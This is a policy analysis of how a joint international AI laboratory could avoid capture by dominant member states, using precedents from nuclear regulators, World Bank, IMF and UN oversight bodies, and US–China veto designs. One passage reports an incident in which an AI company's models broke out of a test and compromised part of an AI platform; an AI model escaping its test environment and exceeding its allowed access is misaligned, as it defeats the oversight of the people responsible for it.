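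In 2006, however, the WHO's cancer research agency estimated about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065. The estimates cover different populations, so they don't contradict each other. But if the IAEA had been able to veto unwelcome findings, it would presumably have blocked the larger estimate. The cancer agency has its own governing council, which may have given it more freedom than the rest of the WHO.

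The Fukushima accident of 2011 provides even less evidence of censorship. In 2013 the WHO estimated that exposure as infants in the most contaminated area had raised girls' lifetime risk of thyroid cancer by up to 70 per cent, from a normal level of about 0.75 per cent. Japanese officials complained that this exaggerated the danger. A presentation at an IAEA meeting lists ten independent experts who worked on the assessment. One of them, Mikhail Balonov, had earlier worked for the IAEA. This is weak evidence of influence, because few people have the necessary expertise, and the WHO would have to draw on the same small group even if it ended the agreement.

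No published document shows the WHO proposing a study and dropping it after the IAEA objected, so deference is a more likely explanation than censorship. The WHO had few radiation specialists and may have been glad to leave a difficult subject to a better-equipped agency. Deference could still have harmed public health, much as World Bank staff can favour an American ally without anyone in Washington asking them to.

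### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated civil nuclear power. In 1957 it published a study estimating that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. An update in 1964–65 raised the figure to as many as 45,000, partly because reactors were getting bigger. The AEC decided not to publish the update and released the papers only in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit. The evidence against the AEC comes from its own files, unlike the evidence against the IAEA.

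Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. It assigned regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. In March 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down because of an error in their earthquake calculations, an expensive decision that an agency promoting nuclear power might well have avoided.

Two weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, which had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and many of its rules. The NRC became considerably stricter afterwards, so the accident may have changed its conduct more than the separation had.

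Political influence also returned through Congress. Senator Pete Domenici later wrote that in 1998 he had threatened the NRC with deep budget cuts unless it changed its approach. The commission moved to a lighter system of oversight, which may have been an improvement, since the old one spent much effort on minor violations. In 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio run several weeks past the date by which NRC staff had wanted it inspected. Plant workers then found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money.

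In 2024 Congress told the NRC to state in its mission that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. Fifty years after the separation, Congress and the president could still push the regulator towards promotion because they controlled its budget, mandate and leadership.

### Japan after Fukushima

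Before 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the ministry of economy, trade and industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry. A 2011 inquiry found that the agency had asked power companies to send people to public meetings to speak in favour of nuclear projects. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner.

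In September 2012 the government replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. As a rule, its staff may not return to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority wrote stricter standards, and no reactor ran in Japan between September 2013 and August 2015. In November 2024 it refused a restart for the first time under the new standards, because there might be an active fault under the reactor, at Tsuruga.

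These decisions differ greatly from the old agency's conduct, but the disaster had also turned the public against nuclear power, so even a regulator inside the industry ministry would have had to become stricter. The Tsuruga refusal is better evidence, because by then the government wanted more reactors running.

The industry ministry kept some influence over the authority. The ban on returning to the ministry did not stop ministry officials from joining the authority, and in 2022 former ministry officials held the top three posts on its staff. That year, staff members met ministry officials privately while the government was preparing to let reactors run for more than sixty years. The authority approved its part of the change in February 2023 by four votes to one, an unusual split.

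### A laboratory that certifies its own models

A joint AI laboratory would have stronger reasons than the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to approve its own work. The AEC promoted an industry that companies owned, whereas the laboratory would have built the model itself. If it depended on sales for funding, a failed safety test would also reduce its income. Its director could sincerely believe that a model was safe and still give too much weight to the tests that supported that belief.

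Keeping the tasks close together has some advantages. People who build a model know best how it might fail, and a separate certifier would need access to the weights, which creates another opportunity for theft. But the certifier could use its own staff to test models inside the laboratory, much as the NRC keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The same treaty can still offer access to AI to persuade states to accept the ban, even if separate bodies provide the access and enforce the ban.

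A separate regulator also depends on what the builder tells it. In January 2026 a Japanese power company, Chubu Electric, admitted that it might have selected earthquake data to suit its application to restart the Hamaoka plant. The regulator had learned of the problem from an informant. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI told the European Union's AI Office about the July 2026 incident in which its models broke out of a test and compromised part of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The EU doesn't own OpenAI and had little reason to protect its reputation, but governments that had jointly paid for a laboratory would have a reason to protect the laboratory's reputation.

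The monopoly would make it harder to keep the laboratory's staff separate from the certifying body's. An American reactor inspector can later work for a university or a foreign regulator, but a specialist in testing frontier models who left the certifying body could work only for the laboratory. A ban on moving between the two would therefore need to come with generous pay and pensions, and might still discourage the best people from becoming inspectors.

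### Three bodies with the same members

The full plan in *A Narrow Path* divides the work among three international bodies. An International AI Safety Commission would set the limits and monitor compliance, a laboratory called GUARD would build AI, and an International AI Tribunal would settle disputes. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* likewise separates its joint laboratory from its monitoring agency.

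This arrangement would help against a director who wanted to hide a bad test result, because she would have to deceive or win over people she did not employ. It would help much less against a dominant member. The same states would sign the treaty, pay for all three bodies and presumably choose their leaders, so a government that could threaten the laboratory's budget could also threaten the commission's.

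Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that n bodies must each approve a model, and each wrongly approves a dangerous one with probability p through its own error. Suppose also that with probability q a powerful member makes all of them approve it. The chance that the dangerous model gets through is:

P = q + (1 − q) · pⁿ

If p is 10 per cent and q is 5 per cent, one body lets the dangerous model through 14.5 per cent of the time. Two bodies reduce this to about 6 per cent, and three to 5.1 per cent. More bodies cannot bring the rate below 5 per cent, because they don't protect against pressure that reaches all of them.

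Reducing q requires the bodies to depend on different states. For example, the members that host the laboratory and supply its chips could run it, while the other members chose the certifier's leaders and paid its budget several years in advance. The strongest members would probably resist, since they would be paying for a laboratory that others could stop. The other members might also abuse their power by delaying certificates until they received better access to the models. A tribunal could order the certifier to give reasons, but it would need judges whom neither group had chosen alone.

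If models could go ahead unless the commission objected, a dominant member with a veto could protect a dangerous model by blocking the objection. Requiring a certificate for every major training run and release would mean that the veto could only cause delay. Withdrawing a certificate should take fewer votes than granting one, because otherwise the member could use its veto to protect any model that had already been certified.

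## Track records of auditors, inspectors and evaluators inside international organizations

Few international organizations answer to a separate regulator. Most have an internal office that audits spending, evaluates past work or hears complaints. The office's staff know the organization well, but the people they criticize may control their budget or access to files.

The World Bank's Inspection Panel hears complaints from people who say Bank projects have harmed them. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) reviews the Fund's past decisions. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) audits programmes and investigates misconduct.

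| | Inspection Panel | IEO | OIOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders | The board, from the president's nominees | The board | The secretary-general, with the General Assembly's approval |
| Who pays | The Bank, under a budget the board approves | The IMF, under a budget the board approves | The UN budget, plus programmes that OIOS audits |
| Who may complain | Two or more people affected by a project | Nobody; the office chooses its topics | Staff and others with information |
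| What it may see | The Bank's staff and files | Internal documents, with disputed limits | All UN records, under its rules |
| Whether it publishes | Yes, after the board has the report | Yes, normally after the board's discussion | Audits, since 2013; investigations mostly stay confidential |
| Who must respond | Management proposes a plan and the board decides | The board endorses advice and management plans how to follow it | Managers report their progress to OIOS |

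### Watchdogs that American money helped create

In 1985 the World Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river. The dam would displace more than 100,000 people, and a protest movement, Narmada Bachao Andolan, fought it for years. In 1992 an outside review commissioned by the Bank found that Bank staff had broken its rules on resettlement and the environment. The board voted to continue anyway. India gave up the rest of the loan in March 1993 and later finished the dam without that money.

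The board created the Inspection Panel that September. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) calls it a concession won by communities harmed by the Bank's projects. These communities had a powerful ally in the US Congress. Representative Barney Frank's subcommittee was holding up money for the Bank's fund for the poorest countries and wanted a complaints body in return.

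The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) has a similar origin. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (1993) found the resources of the UN's existing oversight units "seriously deficient". Congress then withheld part of the American dues until the UN had an independent inspector, and the General Assembly created OIOS in July 1994. Senator John Glenn asked GAO, the congressional audit office, to check the new office's rules, and GAO found that OIOS would have its own budget line and that its head could hire and fire staff. The rules also required managers to report every quarter on what they had done about its recommendations. The United States then released the last 10 per cent of its contribution, as Glenn (1994) told the Senate in *Under Secretary General for Internal Oversight Services at the United Nations*.

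A dominant member can therefore use its financial leverage to secure a safeguard as well as a favour. The American conditions were specific and would have benefited any member that wanted honest accounts. But the United States had asked for an inspector of the UN's staff, and OIOS has no mandate to investigate pressure from member states on those staff.

### Complaints to the Inspection Panel

The members of the World Bank's Inspection Panel first check whether a complaint qualifies, then ask the board for permission to investigate. They compare what the Bank's staff did with what its policies required. They cannot stop a project or award compensation. In its first twenty-five years the Panel received roughly 130 complaints and fully investigated about a quarter of them.

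The first case of the World Bank's Inspection Panel concerned Arun III, a dam planned in Nepal. The Panel found that the Bank had not followed its own policies, and in August 1995 the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, withdrew the Bank from the project. He had been president for only two months, so his own reputation depended little on the dam.

In 1999 the World Bank's board approved a project that would have moved about 58,000 poor farmers, most of them not Tibetan, onto traditionally Tibetan land in western China, but it withheld the resettlement money until the Bank's Inspection Panel had investigated. In 2000 the Panel reported serious breaches of Bank policy. The board rejected management's plan to fix them, and China withdrew its request and said it would use its own money. The investigation kept the Bank from funding the resettlement but may not have prevented it.

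The United States had opposed the China project from the start, and campaigners for Tibet had lobbied hard in Washington. The Panel's findings may have been entirely correct, but they gave a dominant member respectable grounds for a position it already held. An honest inspectorate can still serve one member if that member's enemies are inspected more often.

Other complaints have achieved less. *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability*, an article by the advocacy group Bank Information Center, describes a Bolivian road project where the Panel traced harm to management's failure to follow policy. The affected communities say they have received no redress. In Ecuador, the Panel declined to investigate a census project that the advocacy group blames for stripping Indigenous and Afro-Ecuadorian people of social benefits.

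The Bank's private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), has a separate watchdog, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO). According to Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve*, the CAO, unlike the Panel, can open an investigation without a complaint. This matters where people are too frightened to complain.

On 8 June 2026 the World Bank Group's boards voted to merge the Panel, the CAO and a dispute-resolution service. According to the World Bank (2026), the new body will report directly to the boards and operate independently of management, and the existing bodies will continue in the meantime. In the Bretton Woods Project article, a campaigner who wrote his doctorate on the Panel objects that the boards approved the merger before anyone had written the new body's rules. The task force's final report became public only after the vote. More than fifty civil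 society groups have asked the board to include them in selecting the new head, as the CAO's policy already does. It is too early to say whether the merger will weaken the Panel, but management can more easily influence the rules while they are being drafted.

### The missing files on Greece

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) evaluated the fund's loans to Greece, Ireland and Portugal during the euro-area crisis. Each loan exceeded 2,000 per cent of the country's quota, which is its financial stake in the IMF. The normal limit over a whole programme was 600 per cent. IMF rules allowed such a large loan only if the borrower's debt was sustainable with high probability. Greece's debt did not meet this condition, so when the board approved its loan in May 2010, it also changed the rule to allow an exception when a crisis might spread to other countries.

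*The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* (2016), a report by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, found that the board had made this change without its usual careful review. It also found that negotiating jointly with European institutions had exposed IMF staff's technical judgements to political pressure from an early stage. The European Commission was negotiating on behalf of the euro-area governments, which were creditors as well as IMF members.

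The evaluators could not always find out who had made a decision. Staff gave them many documents, but had prepared many others outside the regular channels and sometimes kept these in personal files. Nobody could find some of the records on sensitive matters. Other papers arrived only after the managing director had intervened and the evaluators had sent staff a draft for comment.

Several board members and senior officials also disputed the evaluators' right to study the 2010 Greek loan. The IEO must not interfere with current programmes, and they argued that this rule covered the 2010 loan because Greece's second loan, which was still running, continued it. Yet in 2002 the board had strongly supported an evaluation of a Brazilian loan that was still running. The evaluators studied the 2010 loan anyway, but left out the second one.

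The board's response was weakest on the recommendations that matter most for capture. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Progress Report to the International Monetary and Financial Committee* (2016) says that directors endorsed clearer guidelines for lending to members of currency unions and a policy on working with regional lenders. Directors supported the principles behind the evaluators' requests for procedures to limit political intervention in technical analysis and for stronger protection against hasty rule changes. Bretton Woods Project's *IMF rebuked over role in Troika* (2016) reports that they merely "noted with concern" the difficulty over confidential documents.

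In January 2016, six months before its board discussed the evaluation, the IMF abolished the exception it had created for Greece. The evaluators were already at work and may have added to the pressure for this change, but the loan had many other critics.

### Doing Business

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries each year by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments cared about their rank because a high one could attract investors. In 2017 the Bank was negotiating with its members for more capital and needed China's support. Chinese officials complained repeatedly about their country's ranking. A draft of the 2018 edition put China 85th, down from 78th the year before.

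Machen, Jones and colleagues at WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank had hired, reconstructed what happened next in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (2021). They interviewed more than three dozen people and reviewed 80,000 documents.

Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if Hong Kong's data counted towards China's score, and were told that China would rank 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. She asked about using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores instead of their average, but that would have raised other countries' scores as well. Her adviser Simeon Djankov then worked with the report's managers to find individual scores that they could defend changing. They changed three, one of them for a law on which experts disagreed, and China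 ranked 78th again.

Two years later, a draft list of the countries that had improved most put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov told staff to get Jordan out of first place. When they found that Jordan's data were correct, they raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice on reforms, some of it aimed at this ranking. Djankov also had staff withhold credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan, whose government he distrusted.

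The Bank's ordinary controls did not catch any of this in time. In January 2018 its chief economist, Paul Romer, publicly questioned Chile's scores and resigned twelve days after his first accusations, according to Center for Global Development's *Data manipulation scandal could topple heads World Bank and IMF explained*. Staff reported the altered data internally only in June 2020, after Djankov had left. Management paused the report that August and called in the internal auditors. According to an external review described by BusinessWorld, one audit found that managers had pressed nine of fifteen staff members to manipulate data.

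Employees told Machen and colleagues that they could not challenge an order from the top without risking their jobs. Djankov had announced at a team meeting that he had connections in the ethics office and would find out if anyone complained about him. Some employees were on short contracts and could have lost their right to live in the United States along with their jobs.

In a statement published by the IMF (2021), Georgieva disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. She denied asking Djankov to get involved. Djankov said he had been in London for most of that period, but the Bank's door records showed that he was in Washington. Kim said his aides might have mistaken his interest in China's ranking for an instruction to improve it. The investigators thought the aides had probably done what they believed he wanted, much as Clark and Dolan suggest Bank staff do for the United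 States.

The evidence against Djankov is strong because emails and door records support the witnesses. The case against Georgieva relies more on interpretation. She thanked a senior director, Shanta Devarajan, for doing his "bit for multilateralism", and she drove to a manager's home to collect a copy of the altered report. Devarajan later said publicly that she had never pressured him to change the data. The investigators did not accuse Chinese officials of anything improper, since governments often lobbied over their rankings.

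The Bank cancelled *Doing Business* on 16 September 2021. By then Georgieva was running the IMF, whose board met eight times on the matter, according to MercoPress (2021). On 11 October the board decided that the evidence did "not conclusively demonstrate" that she had acted improperly. BusinessLIVE's *IMF board backs Kristalina Georgieva but US is still wary* (2021) reported that European governments had wanted a quick decision before that week's annual meetings. The U.S. Treasury's *Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen’s Call with IMF Managing Director* (2021) records the American view that removing her would need further direct evidence. Georgieva won a second term in 2024.

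A high standard of proof is fair to an accused director, but it also suits the governments that chose her, and their representatives were the judges here. The representatives' own conduct came up only afterwards, in a review of the IMF's safeguards. The IMF (2022) promised to clarify how board members' offices may deal with staff who are writing analysis, and to let its ombudsperson hear complaints of undue influence by the board or management.

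### Inflated ratings

Malik and Stone (2018), in *Corporate Influence in World Bank Lending*, looked for a more routine distortion. When a World Bank project ends, its manager's team writes a completion report and rates the outcome on a six-point scale. Good ratings help the manager's career. Malik and Stone's assistants read the reports on 4,206 projects and separately scored how far each project had met its stated objectives. If the team's rating is higher than this score would predict, that suggests the team inflated it.

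When a very large multinational company managed a project under contract, the project's rating was on average about a third of a point higher than its results justified. The Bank also paid out about 7 percentage points more of the promised money on these projects, and 10 points more if the company was American. French, German and British firms showed no clear advantage in payments. Malik and Stone think companies lobby Congress, which contacts the Treasury, which asks the Bank to release the money. UN votes and Security Council seats mostly made no difference at this stage.

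This is suggestive, but the strongest findings depend on few projects. Companies of this size managed about two dozen of the 1,167 projects in the main analysis, or 2 per cent, and American ones managed only about nine. Malik and Stone also admit that they have no direct evidence of lobbying in any particular case. However, they measured project results using the managers' own reports, so if managers exaggerated those too, the true inflation is larger.

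The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group checks these ratings by reviewing every completion report. It disagrees with about a fifth of the ratings and usually lowers those. Managers defend themselves vigorously, which suggests that they take the reviews seriously. But most reviews use only documents, and evaluators visit the site for about a third of projects.

The political scientists Steffen Eckhard and Vytautas Jankauskas, who have compared evaluation units across the UN system, find that whoever controls a unit's budget, staff and agenda has influence over its evaluations. Management has that control in some organizations and member states in others. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services, despite its broad legal powers, still depended on the programmes it audited for part of its funding, and that some managers had refused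 to pay for audits.

Appointments caused another dispute in 2010, when the departing head of OIOS, Inga-Britt Ahlenius, accused Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon of undermining her office, partly by blocking her choice of chief investigator. Ban's officials replied that she had broken the UN's recruitment rules, which required her to consider women for the post. Both complaints may have been sincere. Ahlenius had written authority to choose her staff, but the secretary-general still had to approve senior appointments.

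### Whistleblowers and lawsuits

James Wasserstrom, an American working for the UN in Kosovo, reported in 2007 that colleagues might be taking kickbacks over a planned power plant. UN police detained him at the border, searched his home and put up his photograph at UN offices to keep him out. The UN's ethics office found no retaliation. A UN tribunal disagreed in 2012 and later awarded him $65,000, about 2 per cent of what he sought. In 2014 the appeals tribunal overturned the main part of the award, because staff could not appeal against the ethics office's findings.

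An oversight office can even be a threat to whistleblowers. In 2014 Anders Kompass, a UN human rights official, gave French authorities a confidential report that French soldiers had sexually abused children in the Central African Republic. His superiors suspended him, and the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) investigated him over the leak and cleared him in January 2016. An independent panel criticized the head of OIOS for failing to protect her office's independence.

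People outside an organization might turn to the courts instead, but immunity usually blocks them. *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* began with a coal plant in Gujarat, India, for which the IFC had lent $450 million. Fishermen and farmers complained to the CAO, which found in 2013 that the IFC had not done enough to protect them. Management disputed many of the findings, and the villagers sued in Washington. The Supreme Court ruled for them on immunity in 2019, but a lower court dismissed the suit the next year because the conduct at issue took place mainly in India.

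The UN has much wider immunity under a 1946 convention. American courts dismissed a suit over the cholera epidemic that began in Haiti in 2010. UN peacekeepers had almost certainly caused the epidemic, which killed about 10,000 people.

Immunity protects an organization from its host, but it leaves injured people dependent on whatever remedy the organization offers. An international claims tribunal could hear their cases without giving the host's judges power over the organization.

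### Checks inside a joint laboratory

Investigators had the most effect on Arun III and the Chinese resettlement, where the Bank had not yet paid out the money and someone other than the criticized staff could still refuse it. They had less effect where the loan was already spent, as in Greece, or where management had to correct its own mistakes, as in Gujarat. Publication probably helped, but the IEO also published its findings on Greece, where they had less effect. These are a few well-known cases, and other causes, such as a new president or American opposition, were also at work, so the pattern is plausible but not established.

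At a joint AI laboratory, the rule would require auditors to report to the board before a training run or a release, and the board would have to vote with their findings in front of it. Complaints would have to come mainly from employees, because outsiders would seldom know that anything was wrong. The auditors would also need the power to start investigations themselves, as the CAO can.

An employee who reported the director could lose her job, her visa and any lawful way of continuing her work. The host state should therefore guarantee her residence whatever happens to her contract, and a tribunal outside the director's control should be able to reinstate her quickly.

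Secrecy would limit what the auditors could publish. In December 2004, during the scandal over the UN's oil-for-food programme in Iraq, the General Assembly gave every member the right to request reports from the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS). The laboratory could give its members the same right and remove only technical details that would help someone build or steal a model. It would also need automatic records that the director could not alter, and a rule making it misconduct to conduct official business on private channels.

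The auditors' mandate should also cover the members. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office studied only the IMF's own decisions, not those of the European governments the IMF worked with. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated data irregularities in the World Bank's Doing Business reports, had no mandate to judge China's conduct. A register of every contact between a government and the laboratory's staff about a pending decision would give auditors a starting point, although it would miss employees who act on the largest contributor's wishes without being contacted because they already know what it wants.

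## Shared control by rival powers: deadlock and collusion between the United States and China

A dominant member can pressure an organization's auditors as well as its director. A second member of equal strength might resist that pressure better than any official could. For a joint AI laboratory, the obvious pair is the United States and China, where most advanced AI development takes place. Each would have experts who could interpret the test results and an intelligence service watching the other, and neither would want to do the other a favour. But they could also deadlock, leaving the laboratory unable to make decisions, or agree to run it in ways that benefit them and harm everyone else.

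### Two vetoes and a default

Suppose the laboratory wants to train a new model and both governments review the plan. In this invented example, each government objects to a dangerous model 70 per cent of the time and mistakenly objects to a safe one 20 per cent of the time. They judge independently, so sometimes only one objects. Whether the laboratory can train the model then depends on the default, meaning the outcome when the governments fail to agree.

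If both governments must agree to proceed, development pauses when they disagree. A dangerous model then gets through only when both miss the danger, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the time. If both must agree to stop, development continues when they disagree. A dangerous model then gets through whenever at least one government misses the danger, which happens 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51 per cent of the time.

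| Rule | Dangerous model goes ahead | Safe model held up |
|---|---|---|
| One government decides alone | 30% | 20% |
| Both must agree to proceed | 9% | 36% |
| Both must agree to stop | 51% | 4% |

The default must therefore be a pause for two dominant members to check each other better than one would check itself. Otherwise they do worse than a single member, because each can protect a project that the other wants to stop. However, pausing by default also holds up more than a third of the safe models. The benefit also shrinks if the two governments' judgements are not independent, as when a director deceives both by falsifying the only test report.

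Many treaties require the parties to agree before anything changes. That rule is cautious when applied to a new training run but reckless when applied to a model already in use, because either government could veto the model's withdrawal. The laboratory could make certificates easier to withdraw than to grant, and it could also let permissions expire. For example, a model's licence might lapse after three months unless both governments renewed it.

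### Delay as a bargaining tool

A government can also withhold its consent to win a concession. Suppose both governments must agree to proceed, and the United States loses 10 units for each month of delay while China loses 2, because American companies have more customers waiting. By holding out for three months, China can make the United States lose 30 units while losing only 6 itself. The United States would do better to concede anything it values at less than 30, perhaps a larger Chinese share of the computing time.

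If both governments must agree to stop a project, the advantage passes to the one that gains from it. A model that helped American spies and harmed China would keep running until China gave the United States something in return for agreeing to switch it off.

Trading consent for concessions is ordinary diplomacy, but once each government expects the other to object for gain, it can easily dismiss a real warning. A long pause may also tempt the side that loses more from it to restart its national programme. A deadline for objections would limit the delay, but if the training run went ahead when the deadline passed, the default would again be to continue. It would be safer to make the objecting government give its technical reasons to a panel that could overrule a baseless objection, although both governments would then try to influence the panel.

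A treaty that gave the United States a majority of the votes would avoid deadlock, but it would bring back the problem of a single dominant member.

### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for a joint AI monopoly was proposed but never created. In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to a UN commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, from uranium mines to reactors. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked. Baruch insisted that no state could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

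Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to ban and destroy the bombs first and settle the controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. The United States had reason to fear that the Soviet Union could use a veto to block its own punishment, and the Soviet Union had reason to fear depending on a UN in which the United States could nearly always find a majority. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

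Talks dragged on until 1948, while the United States and the Soviet Union continued their own nuclear weapons programmes. The United States had about ten bombs in 1946 and well over a hundred in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

The plan might have failed even without the dispute over the veto. Dean Acheson, the American official who had overseen an earlier version of the plan, thought Baruch's clause added little, because nobody could punish a great power for a serious violation without risking war. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he would probably have refused foreign inspectors under any voting rule.

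No ban was in force yet, so failing to agree left both sides free to build. Governments negotiating an AI monopoly would start from the same position, however safe the rules they planned for later.

### Four powers in Germany

After Germany's surrender in 1945, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France governed it through the Allied Control Council, which could act only unanimously. Each power's commander also ruled his own zone of the country. When the four failed to agree, each commander did as he liked in his zone, so he lost little from deadlock.

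The council did some useful work, such as repealing Nazi laws. But France, which had not attended the Potsdam conference, blocked the central German administrations that the other three had agreed on there. The first serious deadlock came from the weakest of the four powers rather than from rivalry between the two strongest. On 20 March 1948 the Soviet commander, Vasily Sokolovsky, walked out over Western plans for a separate German government, and the council stopped working. In June the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. By the end of 1949 there were two German states.

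Currency had been a problem from the start. In 1944 the US Treasury had given the Soviet Union duplicate plates for printing the occupation money, so the other powers could not limit how much the Soviet authorities printed. Two governments that each held a copy of a model's weights would have the same trouble limiting each other's use of the model.

The council's history also complicates the case for spreading a laboratory's data centres over several countries. If an American site and a Chinese site could each run the models alone, deadlock would split the laboratory into two national ones. The members could reduce this danger by dividing the encryption keys so that neither site could run the models without the other, but this protection would last only until one government found a way round it.

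The four powers jointly ran Spandau prison, in the British sector of Berlin, for almost forty years after the council ended. Seven Nazi leaders convicted at Nuremberg entered the prison in July 1947. Soldiers of the four powers took monthly turns guarding it, and its four directors had to agree on any change. This arrangement continued through the Berlin blockade and every later crisis. From 1966 the only prisoner was Rudolf Hess, once Hitler's deputy. The Western governments came to favour releasing him, but the Soviet Union refused, so he stayed until he died in 1987.

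Four-power control of Spandau prison probably lasted because the powers had little left to decide. The court had already fixed the sentences, and if the directors disagreed, the prisoners stayed where they were. All four powers had people in the building, so none needed to trust another's reports. German taxpayers paid for the prison, and the Soviet Union gained a regular military presence in West Berlin that it would have lost by leaving. Each power had a veto, but in the 1950s all four agreed to release three sick prisoners early.

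The prisoners were also of almost no use to anyone, so Spandau is a poor precedent for running a laboratory full of valuable software. It is a better precedent for storing an AI model, which two rivals might guard together for decades if the rule were to keep it locked away unless both agreed to release it. Deciding what to build next would be much more like the Allies' joint government of occupied Germany, which broke down.

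### What expires at the Security Council

Because the permanent members can veto resolutions, the UN Security Council's default is to do nothing new. Existing measures that have an end date therefore expire unless the Council renews them, while those without one continue until the Council votes to end them.

In March 2024 Russia, which had been buying weapons from North Korea, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored UN sanctions on that country. The panel's mandate ran out at the end of April, but the sanctions remained in force because they had no end date and Russia could not lift them alone. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team. Members of a joint AI monopoly could do the same to look for a hidden data centre, but not to run tests that required access to the laboratory's models.

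The UN Security Council's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear agreement reversed the usual default. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. The vote to keep the sanctions lifted failed, and they returned in September despite Russian and Chinese opposition.

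Russia and China then refused to recognize the sanctions. A default can settle what the rules are but cannot make a great power enforce them. A computer, however, can enforce some AI rules without anyone's cooperation. If a laboratory's chips needed a new code from both governments every week, either government could stop them by withholding its code.

### Agreement at others' expense

Collusion needs separate treatment because vetoes offer no protection against it. If the United States and China agreed to receive new models a year before everyone else, or quietly agreed that inspectors would concentrate on smaller countries, neither would veto the arrangement.

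The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best-known case of rivals writing rules together. In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts at a disarmament conference in Geneva. The final treaty's ban on nuclear weapons and its compulsory inspections did not apply to the five states that had tested one before 1967. Those states promised to negotiate on disarmament in good faith but set no deadline, and the world's stockpile rose from about 40,000 warheads in 1968 to more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s. India considered the treaty discriminatory and refused to join. The treaty allowed China to keep its weapons, but China denounced it as a superpower plot and joined only in 1992.

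The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call this collusion in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). Each superpower disliked the other's friends getting nuclear weapons, and each could do the most to restrain its own friends. The United States gave up a plan to share nuclear weapons with West Germany and other allies, which had worried the Soviet Union more than any other proposal. Evidently, two deeply hostile powers can still both want to keep others out.

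But the treaty also served the states it restricted. Ireland had campaigned for such an agreement since 1958. A country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours have none either, and few such countries could have afforded an arms race. The weaker states also changed the text. Under early drafts the treaty would have lasted indefinitely, but Italy and others won a 25-year limit, and non-nuclear states secured the promises on peaceful technology and disarmament. In June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Some of those governments depended on a superpower for protection and may have felt unable to refuse, but that does not explain why the members agreed in 1995, several years after the Cold War ended, to extend the treaty indefinitely.

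The NPT is not a clear case of capture, because its unequal terms were public, most of the states that accepted them gained something, and states that disliked them could stay out, as India, Pakistan and Israel did. A joint AI monopoly would largely remove the option of staying out.

Giving other members a veto would help guard against collusion but cause more deadlock. In the example above, adding a third government that judged models equally well would cut the share of dangerous models approved from 9 to about 3 per cent, but raise the share of safe models held up from 36 to 49 per cent. It might be better to limit the smaller members' veto to amendments and rules on who gets access, where delay does less harm and collusion is more likely.

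### A treaty draft with two vetoes

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China jointly control a halt to large training runs rather than a laboratory. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that fears superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their November 2025 draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in MAGIC, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

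An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. New decisions would require consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. Under these rules, the existing limits would stay in force if the two disagreed, which is the safe default.

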